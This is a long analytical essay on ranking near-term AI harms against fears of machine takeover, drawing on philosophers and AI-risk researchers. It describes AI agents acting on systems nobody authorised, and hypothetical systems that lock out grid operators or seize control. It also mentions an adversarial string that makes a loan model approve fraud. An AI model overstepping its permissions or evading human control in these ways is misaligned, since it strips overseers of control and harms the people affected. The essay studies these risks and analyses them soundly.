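# How to rank near-term harms from autonomous machines against fears of human subjugation

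## What machine agency and human subjugation mean in this debate

Autonomous machines raise two sorts of worry, and people have argued for some twenty years about which should come first. One is about damage that existing systems do, or that plausible extensions of them could do, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or a weapon firing on the wrong building. The other is about a future in which machines rule over people. The order matters because a foundation with one grant to give, or a legislator with a single afternoon of hearings, cannot look into everything. Each item to be ranked is a concern, meaning one stated way a technology could cause harm. Much of the disagreement over the ranking is about words, above all what counts as a machine acting and what counts as machines ruling.

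### Machine agency and Moor's four levels

Machine agency is a machine's capacity to pursue goals and act on the world without step-by-step human direction. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan classify a vehicle as autonomous if it can drive many routes and respond to what it encounters on the way, but not a robot that follows one pre-programmed route or is steered by remote control.

Drawing on the work of Daniel Dennett, the philosopher James Moor (2007) wrote in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that people predict the behaviour of a complex program most easily if they treat it as a rational creature with beliefs and desires, and that they can do this without supposing that it really has any. A word processor "wants" to correct a misspelling only in this sense, and a machine can have this kind of agency without being conscious.

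Moor also drew up the scale that most writers in the field still use. It has four levels, which he set out for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009):

- An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety or security ones, built into its design. A cash machine pays out the right sum and limits daily withdrawals, though nothing inside it represents honesty.
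- An explicit ethical agent identifies ethical information about a situation and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor's own illustrations came from fiction, but simple real specimens exist. In Scientific American (2010) Michael Anderson and his co-author described how they had programmed Nao, a commercial robot, to act on an ethical principle that they had derived from particular cases.
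- A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements across a wide range of situations and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example. No machine is known to qualify.

An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes ethical judgements and acts on them without real-time human input. Formosa and Ryan reserve the term for the explicit and full levels of moral agency. They think ordinary engineering could produce a crude explicit agent, such as a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because it is programmed to treat that as the right choice.

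Researchers disagree about where today's systems belong on this scale. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, puts most current applications, from autonomous vehicles to content filters, at the implicit level. He regards explicit agents as largely a research programme, since nobody has an adequate formal ethics or algorithms fast enough to apply one. But Moor allowed that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree, and Formosa and Ryan count a neural network trained on ethical data as at least potentially explicit. On their test, a language model that can reason through a dilemma and then act on its answer is a candidate. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, holds that a moral machine would have to be a full moral agent, not merely model moral behaviour. Formosa and Ryan partly agree, conceding that a kettle that can burn your hand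 does not act in any meaningful sense.

Moor's levels measure a machine's moral capacities but not how much it can do, so a digital watch and a program that controls a dam could sit on the same level. For ranking concerns, this omission matters more than the dispute over the word "agent". Czyszczoń proposes adding complexity, autonomy and predictability as separate measures, which would partly correct the omission.

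The omission also explains why harm does not require the highest level. Moor's example is the "Goodman agent", a program with the millennium bug, which stored years as two digits and so read dates after 1999 as earlier ones. It was harmless until 2000. A home computer that a virus has made send spam also does damage without any inner life. Moor argued that machines can do good without consciousness or free will. A chess program, for example, needs only adequate information and adequate processing of it to play well. The same argument applies to damage, which inadequate processing can also cause.

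Vallor and Bekey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, give a more recent case. In 2011, IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" to a question about U.S. cities. IBM later sold a version to cancer centres, where the equivalent mistake would be a bad treatment plan, which an oncologist would have to distinguish from a good but unexpected one. Vallor and Bekey think such odd outputs are rare in a well-trained network but virtually impossible to eliminate.

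### Human subjugation

Human subjugation is a lasting condition in which machines, not people, decide what happens to people, though it can begin suddenly. Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, describes out-of-control AI "exterminating or enslaving us" and counts both as existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future prospects. Any list should separate the two outcomes, because extermination leaves nobody to rule over and an argument for one does not automatically support the other.

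Arvan's reasoning suggests that subjugation does not require a machine with a mind like ours. He discusses systems that carry out moral rules without understanding them in anything like the way humans do, citing the film *I, Robot* (2004), in which a superintelligence ordered to protect people from harm concludes that it must enslave them for their own good. He argues that a machine strictly aiming to minimise suffering could reach the same conclusion if slavery produced less suffering on balance. Arvan places these systems in Moor's top level because he has in mind machines with cognitive capacities equal to or beyond our own. On his own description, though, they are dangerous because they are highly capable but understand morality poorly, not because they are malicious.

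Subjugation could also arrive gradually and without a revolt. Ari Schulman made this point in the journal The New Atlantis about Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the source of the word "robot". The play's robots rebel, but in Schulman's reading the rebellion only makes obvious a hierarchy that would have existed even if the robots had worked exactly as their makers hoped, with people having less and less left to do.

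If subjugation happens gradually, it is hard to say when it has become "lasting". A bank's computer that turns down a mortgage decides something important about a person's life, but the bank can still overrule or replace the computer. Subjugation begins, if it has a definite starting point, when nobody can overrule or replace the machines any longer, and a society moving slowly in that direction might not notice when this happens.

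The two kinds of concern overlap because near-term harm is defined by the kind of system that causes it, while subjugation is defined by the outcome. Near-term harm comes from systems that exist or are plausible extensions of existing ones. A slow loss of human control that started from ordinary office software would fall under both, so it could not be placed in a ranking that treats them as opposite ends of a scale.

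### Possible, plausible, probable, speculative

People often use four words interchangeably to describe how seriously to take a scenario. To see how they differ, suppose that the software running a regional power grid locks its human operators out of the controls.

Human subjugation by machines is possible if no contradiction and no law of nature rules it out, a standard that almost every story about machines meets. It is plausible if someone can give reasons to think that it could come about from present conditions. Some reasons are that computers already control power grids, and that an operator who relies on a program for access can lose that access when the program fails. Calling subjugation probable is a claim about likelihood, which needs a time period and preferably a number, such as one chance in fifty within ten years (an invented figure). Showing that subjugation is plausible does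 not establish that number.

The scenario becomes speculative when it depends on capabilities or conditions for which there is little direct evidence, such as the software keeping the operators out for years, defeating every attempt to disconnect it, and using the supply of electricity to make the region obey. "Speculative" describes the state of the evidence, not how likely the scenario is. A scenario can stop being speculative because someone has run an experiment, even though its actual chance of happening hasn't changed.

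People easily slip from calling something possible to calling it probable. In a well-known critique, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to one such slip, from "if this were possible" to "this is coming". Formosa and Ryan at least make the step openly. They write that many experts consider artificial general intelligence (a machine able to do whatever humans can do cognitively) probable in the medium term, not just possible. They grant that expert belief does not make something probable, but they take it as provisional grounds for thinking so, and infer from it that fairly general artificial moral agents are probable too. The strength of this inference depends entirely on how good the experts are at this sort of forecast.

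A hazard is a source of possible harm, harm is the damage itself, and risk combines how likely the damage is with how large it would be. A two-ton self-driving car is a hazard whenever it is on the road, an injured cyclist is the harm, and the risk is how likely and how severe such injuries are over some stretch of driving. Vallor and Bekey compare the car with a security robot that patrols a shopping mall and might bruise a toddler's foot. Both machines can behave in ways their makers did not foresee, but their risks differ enormously, and would change again if someone armed the machine or connected it to critical power systems.

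A list of harms can also mislead when it leaves out what would have happened otherwise. In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen repeat a hypothetical case from Peter Norvig of Google, in which robots drive half the cars in the United States and road deaths fall from about 42,000 a year to 31,000. The manufacturers might still face ten thousand lawsuits over deaths blamed on robot drivers. Someone who counted only harms by machines would record a new and alarming category of death but miss the drop of about a quarter in total road deaths. Vallor and Bekey likewise insist that keeping self-learning systems out of driving and medicine carries significant risks of its own.

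### How machine ethicists separated near from far

*Moral Machines* was among the first books to map machine ethics, the study of how to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Its last chapter opens with invented headlines, which Wallach (2010) read aloud to a colloquium on the law of "futuristic persons". In them, robots march on Washington for civil rights, a robot liberation army faces charges of genocide, a trading program amasses a fortune in the currency market, and the UN debates a ban on self-replicating AI. Wallach and Allen asked whether such news would appear in this century or was only material for science fiction writers, and remarked that the literature on giving machines moral faculties was tiny compared with the amount written about speculative futures. None of the headlines describes machines governing people, and the currency program seems much less serious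 than the genocide charge. They all sounded strange in 2009, but that is a poor guide to how likely or severe such events would be.

Wallach and Allen saw a more immediate danger. They argued that machines had become so complex that their designers could no longer predict how they would respond to new inputs, and that these machines were already making decisions that affected people. *Moral Machines*, a review of their book in Philosophy Now, reports that they expected a "catastrophic incident" within a few years, caused by a computer acting without human oversight. *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach's article for the same magazine, names systems that control power grids, financial networks or lethal weapons as the most likely sources of present-day harm to a number of people. By the time of a Yale interview, *Shaping tomorrow's smart machines* (2016), he had added technological unemployment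 to the matters requiring attention now.

They set aside the questions of whether robots could themselves be liable for damage and whether robots deserved rights, calling these "futuristic" for the purposes of the book, but they gave superhuman intelligence a section of the last chapter. Wallach ended his reading by saying that lawmakers and judges would find it difficult to tell social challenges that need an answer from issues that rest on speculative projection. This is roughly the ranking problem, and he did not take it further.

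Allen went further in *The Future of Moral Machines*, a New York Times column published on 25 December 2011. He was sceptical about the singularity, the supposed threshold at which machines of superhuman intelligence suddenly appear. He wrote that its enthusiasts extrapolate from the doubling of computing power every 18 months, and that many of them assume intelligence is fundamentally computation, an assumption that newer work in neuroscience and dynamical systems had put in doubt. Even machines that could follow moral principles seemed remote to him.

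Allen thought the pressing problem was that machines were operating with less and less human oversight in the same physical spaces as people. A year earlier, in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), he had used a battlefield robot and a bank's computer as his examples. When the philosopher Jonathan Dancy objected to how he had framed the task, Allen replied that he did not hold an all-or-nothing view of what current technology could offer. He said he would need a detailed account of the risks before giving up on something more limited than full moral agency. His scepticism about superhuman machines concerned one route to them, through faster chips and a computational theory of mind, and leaves open what to think if engineers build them another way.

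The opposing camp did not claim to know the date either. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) explained that the Singularity Institute, a research group in San Francisco, wanted to work out how to make the consequences of an "intelligence explosion" good. They admitted that they could not say exactly when it would occur, but did not see that as a reason to wait.

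Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman attacked this camp in *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis in summer 2011. They wrote that nobody can know whether super-intelligent machines will ever arrive, and that thinking about machine morality "could be a big waste of time". They thought it was still worth doing, both because advocates of a machine future were gaining influence and deserved an answer, and because military machines with "agency and lethality" were near at hand. Predator drones were flown by remote control and doctrine required a human to approve each use of force, but they expected weapons so fast that commanders would find the wait for approval intolerable.

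They did not set aside the fear of machine rule entirely. In the same essay, they discuss a proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for an "AI Nanny", a system that would know better than people what is good for them, and conclude that individual liberty would then become meaningless. They considered the arrival of superintelligence unknowable but still gave several pages to its political consequences. Six years later, Vallor and Bekey distinguished more firmly between the prospect of AI escaping control and "far less cinematic" dangers that were much nearer, which they called virtually certain to cause great harm unless someone dealt with them promptly.

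All these writers judged how near or far off a harm was by the machines they knew. In 2009 and 2011, those were drones with human pilots and programs confined to a narrow task. A machine that pursued a goal through many steps across other people's computers then belonged with the invented headlines. AI agents now act on real systems, and in several incidents in 2026 they acted on systems that nobody had authorised them to touch. Anyone who ranks these concerns today therefore has to decide again which are near and which are far off.

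## Stating each concern so that it can be compared

People who study the social effects of AI use "near" and "far off" to describe several different things about a concern, not only when it will arise. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared definitions from the literature and found that a single author could change scales halfway through. Miles Brundage, for example, in a guide to AI policy work, defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI has to be. For the philosopher Risse (2019), in *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism*, the long term begins when machines become so sophisticated that people must ask whether they owe the machines moral consideration. By that definition, a world takeover in 2300 by machines without moral standing would be a medium-term problem.

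### Four scales in place of one

Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the two words with four dimensions. They wrote them as choices about what researchers should study, but the same four apply to concerns:

- Capabilities: whether to focus on current AI systems or on much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to focus on immediate effects on society or on possible effects much further into the future.
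- Certainty: whether to focus on issues that are relatively certain and well understood or on more uncertain and speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to look at effects of every size or to give priority to those that may be particularly large.

Each dimension is a spectrum, and a concern can be near-term on one and long-term on another. Take a program that scores loan applications and marks down everyone from a poor district. The program already exists, so the concern is near-term in capabilities. But if families there cannot buy homes and their children inherit nothing, the effect on inequality could outlast the software by generations, which makes the concern long-term in impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers neglect this combination, the long-run effects of systems already in use. The reverse is also conceivable. A trading system far beyond anything available today might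 only disrupt a stock exchange for one afternoon.

A concern's certainty and extremity can also vary independently of how near the required capabilities are. Apps that collect personal data use familiar technology, but nobody knows how they will change what people expect to keep private. A program that helped an army identify incoming missiles would need only present-day capabilities, but its worst error could start a nuclear war.

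Very large effects tend to be speculative, so certainty and extremity often conflict. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this conflict really divides the two camps. On one side, they quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. On the other are funders who say they look first for whatever would affect the most people most deeply.

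In a well-known 2016 argument, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom by claiming that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which most experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superhuman AI was imminent. Etzioni had used evidence about when a capability would arrive to dispute a claim about how bad it would be.

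In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Carlini (2025) tries to reconcile the camps by ranking each worry by the capability it assumes. He judged that mass phishing (fraudulent emails that trick people into handing over passwords or money) needed models little better than those of March 2025. Mass surveillance needed slightly better ones, mass unemployment much better ones, and human extinction better ones still. Ranking by capability works better than ranking by date, since anyone can test what a model can do. But it leaves out how bad each harm is and whether anyone can undo it. A fatal crash, for example, assumes less capability than mass unemployment but can't be undone, whereas a government can help people who lose their jobs.

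### A template, and five concerns stated with it

A person who has to rank concerns needs more than a position on four scales. Before comparing two of them, it helps to fill in the same six entries for each:

- the system that does the harm
- the capability it would need
- the path from normal operation to harm, including the point at which people fail to stop it
- the people who suffer
- how far anyone can reverse the harm
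- the date by which it could happen

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) offers a precedent by pairing six labels (intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity and order) with a step-by-step pathway. For gradual loss of control, three of the six labels are "variable", which fits almost any scenario and gives a ranker nothing to compare. The pathway is more useful because a critic can point to the step that looks wrong.

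The table applies the six entries to five concerns, which cover most of what people in this debate disagree about.

| Concern | System | Capability needed | Path to harm | Who suffers | Reversible? | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A deployed agent exceeds its authority and damages someone's systems | AI agent with access to files, accounts or networks | Exists | The agent takes a step outside its permissions to finish a task, and nobody stops it in time | Owners and users of those systems | Often, with backups; leaked data stays leaked | Now |
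| (b) An autonomous weapon or vehicle kills through misclassification | Car or weapon that acts on its own reading of sensors | Exists | The software mistakes what it detects and acts before anyone intervenes | Road users; civilians near a target | Not for the dead | Now |
| (c) A machine's decision does harm for which nobody is answerable | Program that scores or decides cases | Exists | Staff follow an output that they cannot explain, and the victim finds no one to hold to account | Claimants, tenants, job applicants, prisoners | Partly, if someone finds the error | Now |
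| (d) Decisions pass gradually to machines until people cannot take them back | Many systems in firms, governments and homes | Better or cheaper than people at most work | Each organisation hands over decisions for its own reasons, and people lose the means or the will to reclaim them | Nearly everyone | Early on, yes; at the end, no | Early steps now; no agreed date for the end |
| (e) A system pursuing its own goals seizes control suddenly | One system, or a few | Far beyond people in the skills that matter | The system gains resources and blocks interference faster than people can respond | Everyone | No, by definition | No agreed date |

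Concern (a) is about permission, not competence. An agent that skilfully breaks into a network it was told to leave alone has exceeded its authority, while one that bungles a permitted task has not. Carlini describes a related case in which a bank lets a model approve business loans, and a fraudster finds a string of odd characters that makes the model approve a loan, perhaps thousands of times. The bank still loses the money, but the wrongdoer is human and the remedy is security against attackers, so this case belongs in a separate row.

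Someone stating (a) also has to choose whether to measure the harm per incident or per year. Carlini, writing about models that companies deploy beyond their abilities, was not particularly worried about one failure costing billions of dollars, but he found it plausible that a billion dollars of harm would be spread across a few hundred million people. Each incident would then look trivial, at a few dollars per person, even though the total would be serious.

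In (b), the car and the weapon lead to harm in the same way, but a car's record should be compared with that of human drivers and a weapon's with that of soldiers. A weapon is also meant to kill somebody. If the two are ranked differently, they should be in separate rows. The ranking should also separate misclassification from misplaced trust. Carlini expects deaths when a driver believes that a system with "autopilot" in its name can drive the car, and that can happen even if the software has labelled every object on the road correctly.

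Danaher's *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* gives the clearest illustration of (c). An algorithm flags a welfare claimant as a possible fraud, and an official stops the payments without understanding why the flag appeared or being able to question it. The official formally makes the decision, but Danaher calls that person little more than a "rubber stamp". A legislature could close the gap in legal liability by making the welfare office pay for every wrongful refusal, but there might still be no individual whom it would be fair to blame. The statement of (c) therefore has to specify whether the gap is legal or moral.

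Concern (e) corresponds to what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently cripples its potential. In her account, the single source of disruption is a misaligned superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability whose goals conflict with ours. Its influence spreads quickly because finance, industry and communications are so connected. Nothing then limits its growth, since each gain in computing power makes the next easier. Her definition includes extinction, but (e) covers only the seizure of control. Whether such a system would want power is a separate question, and the table leaves it open.

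### How people might lose control gradually

Concern (d) is the hardest to state because no single event marks it. Two accounts describe how it could come about, and they differ over what people lose.

Danaher starts from the distinction between a moral agent, who can understand moral rules, act on them and take responsibility, and a moral patient, to whom others owe duties and who can suffer or benefit. Adult humans are both. Philosophers usually treat these as statuses that a being has or lacks, but Danaher argues that their expression can grow and shrink, as it does between infancy and adulthood. His argument runs as follows:

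1. Anything that threatens to suppress our moral agency, and to make us behave more like moral patients, threatens some of the foundational values of our civilisation.
2. The way robotics and AI are developing, now and in the years ahead, gives us good grounds to expect that they will do this.
3. So we have good grounds to think that robotics and AI threaten those values.

He supports the first premise with the ancient view that a good life consists in developing virtues such as courage. He adds that liberal states justify rights by people's capacity to run their own lives, and that much moral progress consisted in recognising slaves and women as agents. The second premise rests on three trends. Machines take over paid work, and a basic income would replace the wages but leave people as recipients. Algorithms take over government decisions, which officials merely approve. Personal assistants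 and matching services take over choices about health, leisure and whom to date.

Danaher's argument works only if all three trends happen together, as he partly admits. He grants that losing agency in one area could free people to use it in others, so someone who loses a job might take up politics, and someone shut out of politics might write novels. His evidence that people are losing agency in private life is thin. It comes mostly from dating algorithms and fitness devices, and a person who lets an app choose a running route loses little agency.

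Danaher's conclusion is also milder than human subjugation. He expects no extinction and no superintelligence. He thinks people will keep the capacity to act but lose the need and the desire to use it, so they could still take decisions back if they wanted to. He ends by urging them to exercise their agency now.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) try to show why wanting to would not be enough. They begin by claiming that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, but not automatically. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms and governments both depend on people earning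 money, firms for sales and governments for taxes.

People would lose this second kind of influence if machines did the work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms that insist on close human oversight will lose to firms that don't, and that people will stop training for jobs they expect machines to take. States would follow a similar course. They compare the result with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. Even a dictator now needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated police would not face that risk.

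Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution can't be relied on to restrain a failing one, because influence can do harm as easily as good, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and attitudes. They also argue that fixing the problem in one institution can create it in another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but the state no longer needs their taxes and gains economic power over them. All of this can happen while each manager and minister follows local incentives and every AI system does exactly what its owner asked, without any machines plotting together.

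Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes, and anyone ranking this concern has to specify which one they mean. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps no worse off than today, but no longer direct the economy or the state. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, energy or land even though the economy is growing fast. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, but a reader who cares mainly about welfare might call it tolerable.

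They give no date for either, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's estimate of an outcome more extreme than (d).

The main objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so portray a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Borrowing a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, he thinks technology "opens the door" but people decide whether to walk through it. How they interpret AI will shape what they do, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

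The charge is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they discuss protest and revolution as checks on the state. Kasirzadeh describes citizens who resist surveillance and so provoke more of it. But both include resistance mainly to show it failing, and neither explains why it would fail every time, in every country, over decades. Anyone who states (d) should include this repeated failure as a step in the path, because if a single large country kept people in charge and prospered, the others would have an example to copy.

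### Present harms that raise long-run risk

So far each concern has had its own row, but a harm in one row can make another more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's term "risk factor" for a situation or event that may not itself threaten humanity's future but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens our ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which most people would survive but could lead to nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

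Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace such paths from AI that already existed or clearly soon would. States competing over AI could enter an arms race, which would raise the chance of nuclear or biological war and tempt developers to cut corners on safety. Recommendation algorithms on social media spread falsehoods and deepen political division, which makes it harder to agree on a response to a pandemic or climate change. Surveillance systems could help a repressive government stay in power permanently. Training large models also emits carbon dioxide directly.

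They draw all this as a diagram of arrows, in which tension between states acts on five of their six sources of risk, while changes in the relation between states and citizens act on only one. They call deductions from the number of arrows "speculative at best", and I agree, since one strong arrow can matter more than five weak ones. They also chose to say little about ways in which AI could reduce the same risks, such as by detecting cyberattacks. The diagram therefore shows how present AI could raise long-run risk, but not whether it raises or lowers that risk overall.

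Kasirzadeh goes further than Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, who describe AI as contributing to catastrophes that have other direct causes, such as a nuclear war. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken the systems that society depends on until even a modest event could trigger a collapse from which there is no recovery. The accumulated damage makes the catastrophe possible.

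Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake video has ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments struggling with breakdowns at home cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

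Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The example supports the claim that shocks spread, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it does little to support the claim that recovery would be impossible. The accumulative hypothesis gives good reason to watch how harms interact, and weaker reason to expect permanent collapse.

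It also ends differently from (d). In Kasirzadeh's scenario nobody is in charge at the end, machines included, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario the institutions keep working but no longer need people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* conflates the two. It defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of disruptions that ends in a critical event, but in its example AI displaces human labour until people cannot afford to live. Making power grids sturdier might help prevent the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, but it would do nothing for people whom a smoothly running economy no longer needs.

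### Double counting and vague fears

When one harm makes another more likely, it is easy to count the same risk twice. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war over the next ten years is 1% without an AI arms race and 1.2% with one. A list that enters 1.2% under "nuclear war" and the extra 0.2 percentage points under "AI arms race" counts those 0.2 points twice, for a total of 1.4%. The same mistake can affect a budget. If a treaty and better early-warning systems could each remove the extra 0.2 points, paying for both would not remove 0.4.

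One can avoid this by giving the arms race's direct harms, such as wasted money, their own row and entering the added chance of war in only one place. The five concerns need the same care. When a driverless car kills someone and no one is answerable, the death belongs under (b), and only the family's lack of redress belongs under (c). A welfare office that blindly follows its algorithm causes harm today that belongs under (c), such as a claimant's lost income. It may also be a small step towards (d), but the lost income should not be counted again there.

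Another problem arises when one concern is precise and the other is vague, because people may rank them without comparing them. To illustrate one meaning of "risk", Kasirzadeh multiplies a 1% chance that a language model gives wrong medical advice by an average liability claim of $500,000, which gives an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. "AI will take over" has no such figures, so people who like numbers may dismiss it. Others may rank it first because "take over" can include every disaster they can imagine, while the medical concern covers only one patient and one bad answer.

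A vague concern is better clarified by fixing a few things that a forecaster could check than by adding vivid detail. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario reads as more believable because it names the share of jobs lost and the number of continents without power, but each extra detail can only lower the chance that the whole scenario comes true. For (e), an invented version might read: "Before 2050, an AI system takes control of the power supply of a large country against the will of its government and keeps it for at least a year." This leaves out much of what people fear about machine rule, and a year is hardly lasting, but two people who disagree about it can each estimate its probability. If nobody is willing to defend the date, that entry should stay blank.

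## Screening scenarios for plausibility

Some concerns don't merit much study, even when they are clearly stated. Screening means deciding which ones deserve a close examination of the arguments and evidence, before anyone estimates their probability. Many ideas about how to screen come from a dispute over nanotechnology (engineering matter at the molecular scale) that began among philosophers around 2007. Intelligent machines were one of their examples from the start.

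### Nordmann's case against "if and then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, complained about sentences that start with a technology that might exist one day and finish with a consequence that needs attention now. By the end, the reader has forgotten the "if". He called this foreshortening the conditional. One of his examples, which he attributed to the futurologist Ian Pearson and many others, was that if smarter machines come to act more and more on their own, we must rewrite the criminal law so that courts can hold a machine responsible.

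Stated honestly, that sentence means only that legislators would face a question if machines came to act on their own to a sufficient degree. In the foreshortened version, they have work to do this session. Nordmann compared the sentence with a warning that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if global warming continues. That warning is also conditional, and people responded by asking whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, rather than by writing an ethics for life under water. Both questions are about the present and the past, and the answers determine whether the condition can be met.

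The criminal code example has another gap, which he did not discuss. Even if machines do gain that much agency, it doesn't follow that the law should hold them responsible. A court could instead hold liable the company that built the machine, or the customer who set it running. A scenario's conclusion can fail to follow even when its premise is true, and people arguing about the premise may not notice.

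One of Nordmann's three objections to reasoning in this way was that it is credulous. He cited the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words on a screen by concentrating. The patients had managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 at a similar rate of progress. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentrating to transmitting thoughts. The rising speed measured a different ability from the one being forecast. Checking for this mismatch is also useful for AI, because a chart of how long a task a program can complete does not, by itself, show whether the program would resist being switched off.

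He also objected that ethical concern is scarce, and that people waste it on incredible futures. While ethicists debated machines that read minds, doctors were already using deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes change a patient's movement or mood at the flick of a switch. He found this more disturbing, and it was happening. (He assumed that concern is scarce; whether it is in fact is a separate question.)

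His remaining objection was that questions about radically improved humans are unintelligible, because we cannot imagine ourselves as something other than we are. He asked whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi, and answered that we have no vantage point from which to tell. This objection is weak against a sudden seizure of control by a machine, since people know what it is like to be ruled by someone who won't listen. It is stronger against a gradual loss of control. If people's wants change as it happens, as Danaher expects, those alive at the end may not mind the result, and it is unclear whether their judgement or ours should count.

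Nordmann also separated physical possibility, meaning what the laws of nature allow, from technical possibility, meaning what humans can build. Forecasters often prove the first and then assume the second. Nordmann took the idea partly from the logician Alasdair Urquhart, who had made a similar distinction about computers. Urquhart's example of something that exists only in the mathematical sense was a machine that succeeds at Turing's imitation game by passing for a human in conversation.

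That example is out of date, since chatbots now often pass for people in short versions of the game. Urquhart's point may still hold for a machine that stores a ready answer to every possible conversation, because no computer could hold them all. But engineers built these chatbots with a different design. Showing that one design is impossible to build therefore doesn't show that the result is impossible to achieve, and a verdict of "technically impossible" should include the date it was made.

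Nordmann's attack on Nick Bostrom is the passage that matters most for ranking AI concerns. Bostrom had written in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann read this to mean that we must take seriously anything we can't be sure is impossible. He compared it with the creationist demand that evolution be proved absolutely or taught alongside creationism.

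Nordmann was right that the inference, as he stated it, admits any scenario, since nobody can prove that aliens won't arrive by 2050 either. But Bostrom's more modest claim, that a forecast of no human-level AI is also a forecast and needs support, withstands this objection. Companies also now spend large sums trying to bring about the prospect that Nordmann called "incredible".

His own essay contains a better test. He wrote that one can recognise a reasonable extrapolation without examining the imagined future, for example by seeing that the scenario is the basis for research that someone is funding now. Several AI companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, so the idea deserves scrutiny by this test, though he would want people to examine the companies' claims and plans, not draft laws for the day the plans succeed.

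### Roache's reply

In 2008, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that the issue of speculation is a distraction. In her view, ethicists and scientists should concentrate on maximising what is most valuable, and a scenario can be important for that purpose whether or not it is speculative. She added that keeping speculative scenarios out of ethical debate would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics.

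Roache deliberately set aside two of Nordmann's complaints: that foreshortening makes scenarios look more probable than there is reason to believe, and that some of the questions are unintelligible. She thought neither was a compelling case against speculation. But for ranking concerns, the complaint about probability is the important one. Maximising value requires knowing roughly how likely each outcome is, so a habit of speech that inflates likelihoods spoils the calculation she recommends.

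Roache and Nordmann disagree most clearly about disasters that are very unlikely and very large. Roache pointed out that cost-benefit analysis can recommend preparing for a remote outcome if it is bad enough, and criticised John Weckert and James Moor for counting only "credible" threats. Nordmann took the opposite view in a later essay, *(Im)Plausibility2*, using the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that destroys the Earth. He wrote that the size of the disaster does not make up for its low probability, and that the idea had not proved worthy of sustained discussion.

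Physicists did discuss whether the collider could destroy the Earth. CERN, which runs it, commissioned safety reviews before switching it on. The reviewers argued, among other things, that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years and the planet has survived. The fear was unfounded, but people could say so with confidence only because somebody had checked, and checking took very little effort compared with what was at stake.

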